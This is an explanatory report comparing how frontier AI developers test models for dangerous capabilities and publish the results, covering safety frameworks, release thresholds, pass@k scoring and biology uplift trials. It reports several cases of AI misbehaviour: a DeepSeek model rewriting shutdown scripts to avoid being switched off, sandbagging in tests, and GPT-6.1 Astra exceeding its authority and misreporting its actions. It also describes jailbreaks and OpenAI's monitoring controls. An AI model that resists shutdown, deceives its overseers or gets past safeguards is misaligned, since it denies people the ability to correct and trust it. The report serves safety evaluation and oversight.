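# Safety evaluations and disclosures of frontier AI developers compared, across companies, countries and open-weight releases

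## Which companies, risks and documents are compared

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Most of them test their new models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. For example, they check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives the people it works for. They publish some of the results, mainly in system cards, which are public documents describing a model's tests, risks and safeguards (some companies call them model cards or model reports). Many developers also have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them.

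The developers run most of these tests themselves and choose what to publish. Public and private outside bodies, usually called external evaluators, also test some models. A few organisations grade the companies themselves.

### The companies and their models

The choice of companies follows the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. The institute graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. To choose them, it looked at rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and at which companies were still investing in new frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

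The table lists each company's flagship model. For Meta, xAI and Mistral, this is the flagship as of June 2026. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model.

| Developer | Country | Flagship | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 series | Closed |
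| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 Astra series | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | United States (lab in London) | Gemini 4 series | Closed |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | Closed |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.1 | Closed |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open |
| Z.ai (also Zhipu) | China | GLM-5.3 | Promised at launch |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 3 | Open |

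A company's reputation for openness doesn't reliably predict its entry in the last column. DeepSeek still publishes weights, and *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) lists its V4.1 Flash among October's open releases. But in December the company said it would withhold the weights of any model that reaches the global frontier in a risk area unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 to paying subscribers and said the weights would follow "soon" (*Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model*, 2026). Twelve days after that article, it released the weights of a sister model, GLM-5.3-Flash (TechNode, *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights*, 2026).

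Alibaba has moved furthest from open weights. In November it withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, though it had released those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). A few weeks later it released the weights of the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to TechNode. Meta, which became known in AI for its open Llama models, kept Muse Spark closed.

Some of the choices in the list of nine companies are a little arbitrary. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the Future of Life Institute made its selection in April, but the institute kept it for one more round because of its sustained investment. Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, is absent, although Stan noted that Alibaba's own charts show its Qwen4-Max losing to Kimi K3.1 by 48.5 to 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test.

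### Three kinds of test

A dangerous capability evaluation tests what harm a model could help cause if it tried. The result doesn't show how the model tends to behave, so propensity evaluations test that separately, for example by checking whether the model deceives. In a safeguard test, testers try to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop people from misusing the model.

*DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, covers capability, propensity and safeguards in the August version of DeepSeek's flagship model. On capability, Concordia AI found that the model could help users find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. On propensity, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases, or 12 percent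 with added guardrails. These percentages need some caution because Concordia AI often saw evaluation awareness on the shutdown test, meaning that the model recognised it was being tested and may have behaved differently. On safeguards, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when the evaluators used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's refusals, and adapted them during testing.

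DeepSeek also sorts its own tests into capability, propensity and the effectiveness of mitigations, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's December policy. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), another Chinese news report, gives the company's reason, which is that a model that can deceive is a different case from one that can deceive but is not inclined to.

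In practice the categories overlap. A model may score badly on a test of weapons knowledge because it lacks the knowledge or because it refused to answer, and a tester who mistakes a refusal for a lack of knowledge will underestimate the model's ability. Developers therefore work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability during a test.

Safeguard tests depend heavily on how people access the model. A developer that runs its own service can screen requests, monitor for abuse and close accounts. These protections run on the company's servers and, as 刘 explained, are not included when someone downloads the weights. DeepSeek therefore says it will leave them out when testing any model it plans to release openly.

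### Which risks count

Developers aim these tests at catastrophic risks, those that could kill large numbers of people or do damage on a similar scale. Some of the same risks may be existential, meaning that they could end humanity or permanently take its future out of human hands. Four areas matter most:

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** The usual worry is a model that lets people with modest training make a known weapon, or lets experts design a worse one.
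- **Cyberattack.** A model might automate attacks on critical infrastructure or make them much cheaper.
- **Automated AI research.** A model that can do the work of expert AI researchers could speed up the development of its own successors.
- **Loss of human control.** People might lose the ability to steer, change or shut down an AI system.

Automated research is included because of its possible consequences, since faster experiments do not kill anyone directly. If AI systems improve AI systems, their capabilities could grow faster than the methods for controlling them. Several reviewers for the Future of Life Institute thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were hurrying towards this kind of self-improving AI, and that people might permanently lose control of it. Existential concerns are mainly about automated research and loss of control, although an engineered pandemic could also be an existential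 risk.

Companies differ in which risks their safety frameworks cover. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve published frameworks, found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Meta at that point covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited it with provisions on loss of control as well. DeepSeek lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but has no separate heading for automated AI research.

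One reviewer for the institute thought that developers defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly, did not explain how they chose their risks, and were "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. Tests for weapons and runaway research would not catch such harm, so a company can do well on all four areas above while its product injures people in more ordinary ways.

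### From a threat scenario to a release

Work on a test begins with a threat model, which describes how harm might happen. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of its members' practice, describes developers working with specialists to identify who an attacker might be and which step currently stops them. The specialists might conclude, for example, that novices who want a biological weapon mostly fail at the laboratory work. Meta has published some scenarios in its framework, including one in which small groups of low and moderate skill consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models.

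The scenario determines the test. If laboratory work is the obstacle, the developer can ask the model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. It can also have novices attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty, some with the model and some without, and measure the difference in their performance, called uplift. Outsiders see only the scores the developer publishes. An external evaluator sees somewhat more, depending on its access. Concordia AI used DeepSeek's programming interface, so it could send prompts and read answers but could not look inside the model.

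Next the developer compares the results with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model that reaches it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment. That rule is public, but the decision is made in private, and it can be hard to tell who makes it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that OpenAI's leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and the institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment against the wishes of its executives. DeepSeek need only record the safety margin for its most capable open models internally.

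The company publishes a system card based on this work, usually at or near release. The card gives most outsiders their fullest view of the work, but the company that writes it is also selling the product. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Release is the easiest step to observe because anyone can see whether a company offers the model to selected customers, to the public or as a download. Open weights also let independent researchers repeat the tests for as long as they like, but they don't show what the developer did before release. By then, the developer may have been using the model inside the company for some time, which is called internal deployment. OpenAI told the institute that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". None of the other eight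 companies disclosed how its external tests related to internal use.

### How the practice arose

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more companies signed later, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute found no framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai, though it gave them slight credit for having signed safety commitments. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they neared their red lines. Those pledges were voluntary, but lawmakers have since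 made some disclosure compulsory through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and the European Union has a code of practice under its AI Act.

### Safety, testing and disclosure

Readers of system cards and league tables often treat three separate questions as one: how safe a model is, how well its developer tested it, and how much the developer disclosed. Safety depends on what the model can do, what it tends to do, and which safeguards are in place when it is used. Good testing reduces uncertainty about these factors without changing them, and disclosure lets other people judge the testing.

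Anthropic, the most open company on the list, earned the highest overall grade in the institute's index, helped by its relatively strong transparency. It also built one of the most dangerous known hacking tools. According to the same document, its Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working exploits for them, in some runs for under $50. The public knows this partly because Anthropic tested the model and reported what it found.

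DeepSeek shows the opposite mismatch. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post story, based on unnamed sources, that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The evaluation's scope and timing were not available. In summer 2026, DeepSeek received an F from the institute, which admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. In November 2026, Concordia AI reported that the August version of V4 Pro, released after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas tested. Concordia AI did not conclude from this that the model was safe. The model broke safety rules much more often without external guardrails, and anyone who downloads the weights can run it without them.

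DeepSeek posted a policy on its website on the evening of 3 December. In it, the company undertook to publish a model card with every general-purpose release, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). By the next day the policy had gone from the website, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), which was based on copies that other people had saved.

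## How a capability test is run and how it decides a release

Before comparing a model with a capability threshold, a developer has to choose which version to test, what tools to give it and how many attempts to allow. Each choice can change the score substantially. Companies also differ in what they promise to do about a high score, and several have loosened those promises since early 2025.

### One test from start to finish

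A common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag challenge. Testers set up a computer system with a known weakness and hide a short string of text, the flag, inside it. The model passes if it breaks in and finds the flag.

The testers first pick a version of the model. Testing a copy saved partway through training can give a warning early enough to act on, though the Frontier Model Forum cautions that testers may learn little from running a benchmark on an early model that has not yet been fine-tuned, meaning trained further to shape it for use. A test just before release gives better evidence about the product but leaves less time to add safeguards. If training continues after the test, the released model will not be the one that was tested.

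Next, testers deal with refusals. A model with safety training may decline to break into anything, so many testers use a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Its score is closer to what an attacker could get with a good jailbreak. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is harder to deal with because it looks like inability. The Forum lists checking for refusals and sandbagging as good practice before treating a low score as a lack of ability.

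A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs agent software to run its commands on a computer and feed back the results. A model with a debugger, a way to keep notes and plenty of computing time may solve challenges that the same model fails without them. Anthropic at first set the effort required in testing at 1 percent of compute. In 2024 it switched to a general requirement to match the effort it expects from real adversaries, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

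The model then usually makes several attempts, because it may fail once and succeed the next time. Scoring is easy here, since a program can check the flag. It is much harder for something like a laboratory protocol, where experts may have to judge whether the instructions would work.

The score is easier to interpret next to a human baseline. Testers can give professionals the same challenge, or they can measure uplift, which is how much the model improves people's results. To measure uplift, they must decide what tools people working without the model may use. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons assumes no generative AI at all, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world where the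 best AI models are those of 2023. These fixed baselines matter because almost anyone can now use a good AI model. If developers compared each new model only with the last one, each might seem to add little while the total danger kept growing.

Finally, the developer compares the result with its threshold, which usually takes judgement. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can discover new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human help. A model that fails easy capture-the-flag challenges is almost certainly below that level, but solving all of them doesn't show that a model has reached it, because the model might still fail against a defended network. The developer would then need a harder test.

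### Why the number of attempts matters

Testers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. To estimate it, they make n attempts, count the successes, c, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of possible batches with no success.

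Suppose a model attempts a challenge 16 times and succeeds twice. With k = 1, the fraction of batches containing only failures is 14/16, so pass@1 is 12.5 percent. With k = 12, there are 1,820 possible batches, and 91 of them, or 5 percent, contain only failures, so pass@12 is 95 percent. From the same 16 attempts, one company could truthfully report that the model usually fails and another that it nearly always succeeds. The 95 percent figure is also rather fragile, since one success instead of two would have lowered it to 75 percent.

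Developers' published scores are not always directly comparable, because some allow more attempts than others. In a 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic reported pass@30 on capture-the-flag challenges, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds, while OpenAI reported pass@12. A model with an independent 5 percent chance of success on each attempt would score about 79 percent by Anthropic's measure and 46 percent by OpenAI's.

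There is no general way to convert one figure into the other, because the effect of extra attempts depends on how a model's successes are spread across tasks. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50 percent at any k. A model that solves every task in two of 16 attempts scores lower than the first at pass@1 but much higher at pass@12. To compare the two companies' models, a reader needs scores at the same k for both, or the number of attempts and successes on each task.

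The best number of attempts (k) depends on the threat. An attacker who can retry easily and can tell when an exploit has worked needs only one success, so a high k is realistic. A low k suits an attack where the first failure sets off an alarm, or a novice who has twelve laboratory protocols and doesn't know which one is right. For multiple-choice biology questions, OpenAI instead used consensus@32, which takes the most common of the model's 32 answers, so one lucky answer doesn't help.

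### What companies disclose about elicitation

The same Future of Life Institute comparison found large differences in how companies described their elicitation. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported using tools and repeated attempts in some tests, and both tested helpful-only models. Anthropic gave its models tools and agent software in automated biology tests and reported pass@5 on long virology questions. OpenAI often reported only pass@1 on self-improvement tests. Neither company reported fine-tuning a model on the dangerous subject, which someone with the weights could do.

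The Future of Life Institute found no mention of these elicitation methods from Google DeepMind or Meta, and no tests from xAI. Google DeepMind and Meta may have elicited their models' capabilities well without describing it. Both had promised full elicitation in the frameworks that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* surveyed, but xAI had not. By mid-2026 the institute credited Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. It had also reviewed some xAI evaluations by then, but found "gaping holes" in them, including a lack of data on automated AI research.

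None of these 2025 entries shows whether a company tested the exact version it released. Testing a helpful-only model gives a reasonable idea of what the released model can do, but it doesn't measure how well the released model's refusals hold up, and later training can also change ability. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro is clearer on this point because it identifies the August version as the one tested.

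### Ruling a danger out or in

One convincing demonstration may be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, but to rule the danger out, a developer has to show that the model lacks the ability even when testers try hard to elicit it. Weak elicitation is therefore most harmful when a developer wants to rule a danger out, since a careless test makes a dangerous model look safe.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that starts with the cheapest evidence. If a new model consistently scores below one that the developer has already judged safe, that may be enough to judge the new model safe too. Otherwise, the developer can check whether the model removes a bottleneck that experts have identified in an attack, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If the bottleneck remains, the developer can argue that the model is safe, but this argument fails if the experts picked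 the wrong bottleneck. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack, which takes more time and money but relies less on the experts' guess.

Even when a model reached Critical, the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework, the company released it with more safeguards after a delay of a few weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, it had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber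 actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable broad release so far.

Some frameworks include early-warning levels to give developers time to prepare. Anthropic once required a sixfold buffer between its current models and a threshold. It dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. At the same time, it turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a checkpoint, which prompted more testing and faster preparation but did not automatically require stronger safeguards. OpenAI also set out plans for stronger safeguards and wider testing in June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, according to its August statement on Astra.

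Reviewers often ask for numerical thresholds, and the Future of Life Institute recommended them to Anthropic. Numbers would make it harder for a company to reinterpret a threshold when a model gets close to it. But a useful number can be hard to find, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if two years' expected AI progress happens in one year, plausibly because of automated research. For example, if effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

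In July 2026 Anthropic revised this threshold again to specify that it is not met when AI tools greatly speed up research but other causes slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic wants to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The decision is defensible, but it means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research before the second test is met.

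A numerical threshold doesn't necessarily bind a company's release decisions. xAI relies on quantitative benchmarks more than most companies do, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its deployment decisions.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

The table compares the companies' rules. The rules for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from the framework texts that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* surveyed in December 2025. All three companies have updated their frameworks since first publishing them. The last column draws on the Future of Life Institute for every company except Anthropic.

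| Developer | What crossing a threshold triggers | Who decides or can override |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safeguards planned for each risk; delay only under conditions tied to competitors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and a trust |
| OpenAI | At High, safeguards before deployment; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group |
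| Google DeepMind | Mitigations, with conditions for halting deployment and development | Unclear who can stop a deployment against executives' wishes |
| Meta | At critical, an end to development if Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Meta; the institute asked it to set up audits |
| xAI | Conditions for halting deployment, none for halting development | No procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision |

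Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this wording could allow a very dangerous model to stay below the threshold because a rival's model was already just as dangerous.

Anthropic separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a well-funded team design new biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past their protections. Anthropic itself promises only to apply at least its current safeguards to more uses and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats. It says it cannot commit to meeting the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

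At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out and interpreting the policy, usually make the final decision. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on how its risks compare with those from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve it. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report and can report suspected breaches. These checks make a bad decision harder to hide, but usually nobody outside the executive team has to approve the decision.

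A Critical finding at OpenAI has practical effects during development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now isolates Astra from the internet more strictly and monitors the model whenever it is used with tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

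### The retreat from pause pledges

Anthropic's earlier policy was a promise to keep its own risks at an acceptable level whatever other companies did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe it as including a commitment to pause. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with promises to delay in two situations, both limited to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

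- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

This leaves out a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably the situation that worries people most. Anthropic argues that stopping alone in such a race could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In April it added that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it did not commit to doing so.

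OpenAI loosened its rules earlier. It had once said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it can release a High-risk model after adding sufficient safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as this does not raise the overall level of risk. Experts were divided on the changes, with some praising the clearer risk categories and the attention to newer threats such as autonomous replication.

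The Future of Life Institute included Google DeepMind and Meta in the same retreat. Its reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts and said that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. But Anthropic itself confirms that its new promise depends on competitors, unlike its old one.

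Critics also object to breaking a promise at all. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious public goals. He may be right that rigid rules written in 2023 fit later models badly, but a safety pledge matters most when it is hard to keep, and outsiders now have less reason to expect any company to keep one then.

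In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a joint pause within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support. The Future of Life Institute noted that all of them wanted companies in several countries, including China, to stop together on verifiable terms. Nobody had defined what would start or end the pause.

A few weeks after that report came out, OpenAI paused some of its work unilaterally. For two weeks in summer 2026, it stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It cited the evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks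 first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed.

The episode weakens the argument that no company can stop unless its competitors do too, though two weeks is a very short test. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework it was following. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would add a check well before release, when a dangerous model may already be running inside the company.

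### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Gangwar (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company expected the new model to be much better at working without human help. OpenAI cancelled the launch in late September after internal tests.

According to *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One tested whether it did only what it was authorised to do, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done. The two failings are worse together, because users can't easily correct a model that exceeds its authority and then hides it.

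Test results clearly stopped this release, but they came from propensity evaluations rather than capability tests. The thresholds in OpenAI's framework cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not deception, so OpenAI seems to have held the model to a standard outside its published thresholds. GPT-6 Astra had crossed the highest cybersecurity threshold, but OpenAI released it with extra safeguards. The company apparently thought it could contain a dangerous ability more easily than a tendency to deceive.

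Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision to scrap the model but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI had chosen the tests and the standard, and could have released the model if its leaders had judged the results differently.

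## Tests for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks

Developers test for biological, chemical and cyber dangers in similar ways, starting with quick question sets and ending with exercises that take days or weeks. But the results are harder to interpret for biology than for cyber, because a language model can only advise the person doing the laboratory work for a biological attack, whereas a model with the right software can carry out much of a cyberattack itself.

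Chemical weapons usually get less attention than biological ones. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cover chemical risk. For Claude Opus 4.7, released by June 2026, Anthropic used two chemistry experts and nine biologists.

### Questions about laboratory work

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. The Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, has multiple-choice questions about problems in virology laboratories, some with images. Experts average 22.1 percent. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent, according to Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026). OpenAI's o3 had already done better than 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialities in early 2025, according to METR (2026).

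A model can sometimes reach the right multiple-choice answer by ruling out the others, so OpenAI also uses tests with written answers. Its version of ProtocolQA, a test about fixing laboratory procedures, has 108 short-answer questions. Nineteen people with PhDs also answered them. Another test, TroubleshootingBench, has three questions on each of 52 expert-written protocols. An expert at the 80th percentile scores 36.4 percent on it.

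All these tests describe the problem for the model. In a real lab, a novice first has to notice that something has gone wrong and work out which details matter. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a wrong answer.

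### Expert red-teaming, long tasks and biological design

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to plan an attack with the model's help and then rate how much it helped. Anthropic's experts rate this uplift from 0 to 4, where 0 means nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search and 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. They also rate the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3.

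The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it a score of 0. With so few raters, one person's experience can change the results a lot. The feasibility scores are also hard to attribute to the model because the experts guided it towards the plans they were rating.

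The red-teamers also generally worked with an earlier helpful-only model, and Anthropic suspects that its scientific weaknesses were somewhat worse than those of the released model. Anthropic's verdict relies partly on those weaknesses, and the company says this modestly reduces its confidence.

Long agentic tasks require the model to work through a whole process using software tools. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two virology planning tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. These tasks end with a design on a computer, which may not work in practice. Anthropic plans to drop a related test of whether models can design DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' screening, because the test's automatic grader can pass designs that would not work biologically and fail some that might.

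Biological design tasks measure a more specialised skill. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied a task that gives the model RNA sequences with scores for an unknown property. The model must predict the scores of other sequences, then design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

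Mythos 5.1 scored above the 75th percentile of these people on design and above the 90th percentile on prediction. In a second task, without being given any training data, it predicted which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly better than a standard protein model did. Anthropic treats the two tests only as early indicators of whether a model can design new biological sequences and predict how new virus shells will behave. A weapons project would also need people to choose a sensible goal, test the designs and notice when the model was wrong.

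Anthropic looked at some of those broader skills in a tabletop exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and help from specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to write a research plan. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, but graders could not reliably tell their plans apart, and the best general team received the highest score for innovation. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise did not test this because every team used it.

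### The wet-lab trial

The best public evidence on whether models that score well on tests also help people succeed in the laboratory comes from a randomised trial that Panoplia Laboratories, now called Active Site, ran in summer 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted the main steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy.

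The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. They then had to choose their own materials and methods during 39 four-hour sessions, with no technical guidance from staff. The people judging the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

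The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed them (5.2 percent), as did five without models (6.6 percent). The success ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling.

Models seemed to help more with growing cells. In the model group, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent in the other group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier.

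Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the low completion rates. They estimated that access to AI models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with access also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 recorded steps in the procedures. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend, which seems fair, although the trend is uncertain.

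The trial was too small to answer its main question reliably because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, but the observed rate without models was 6.6 percent. Doubling the odds of success would have raised that rate to about 12 percent, and the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting such an increase.

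The participants' experience partly explains why the models did not help more. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without models became more convinced that models would have helped them.

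### Do written scores predict real attacks?

A common objection to tests like the Virology Capabilities Test is that answering questions correctly is weak evidence of being able to help with a real attack. The trial partly supports this. Participants had access to o3, which had outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions, but they gained no clear advantage in finishing the core tasks. A developer can't conclude from a high score on a written test that a novice can now make a virus.

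But the trial doesn't show that such scores are irrelevant. It could easily have missed a doubling in success, and it tested models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. It measured novices working alone, while a real group might include a trained biologist who can spot a model's mistakes. However, the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which real attackers would have to obtain.

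Models do seem to help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, tested novices on several biology benchmarks and found that those who could use models did substantially better than those who had only the internet. Together, the two studies suggest that models remove planning obstacles faster than practical ones. The practical obstacles offer some protection as long as practical skill remains scarce, but less against people who already have that skill.

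### Why flagship models rarely get an uplift trial

Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Opus 4.6. One tested whether models could act as an "expert creative biologist". In the other, people with PhD-level expertise had to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. The Future of Life Institute describes both trials without giving participant numbers or effect sizes. The virus trial tested planning rather than laboratory skill, so it can't settle the question the wet-lab trial left open.

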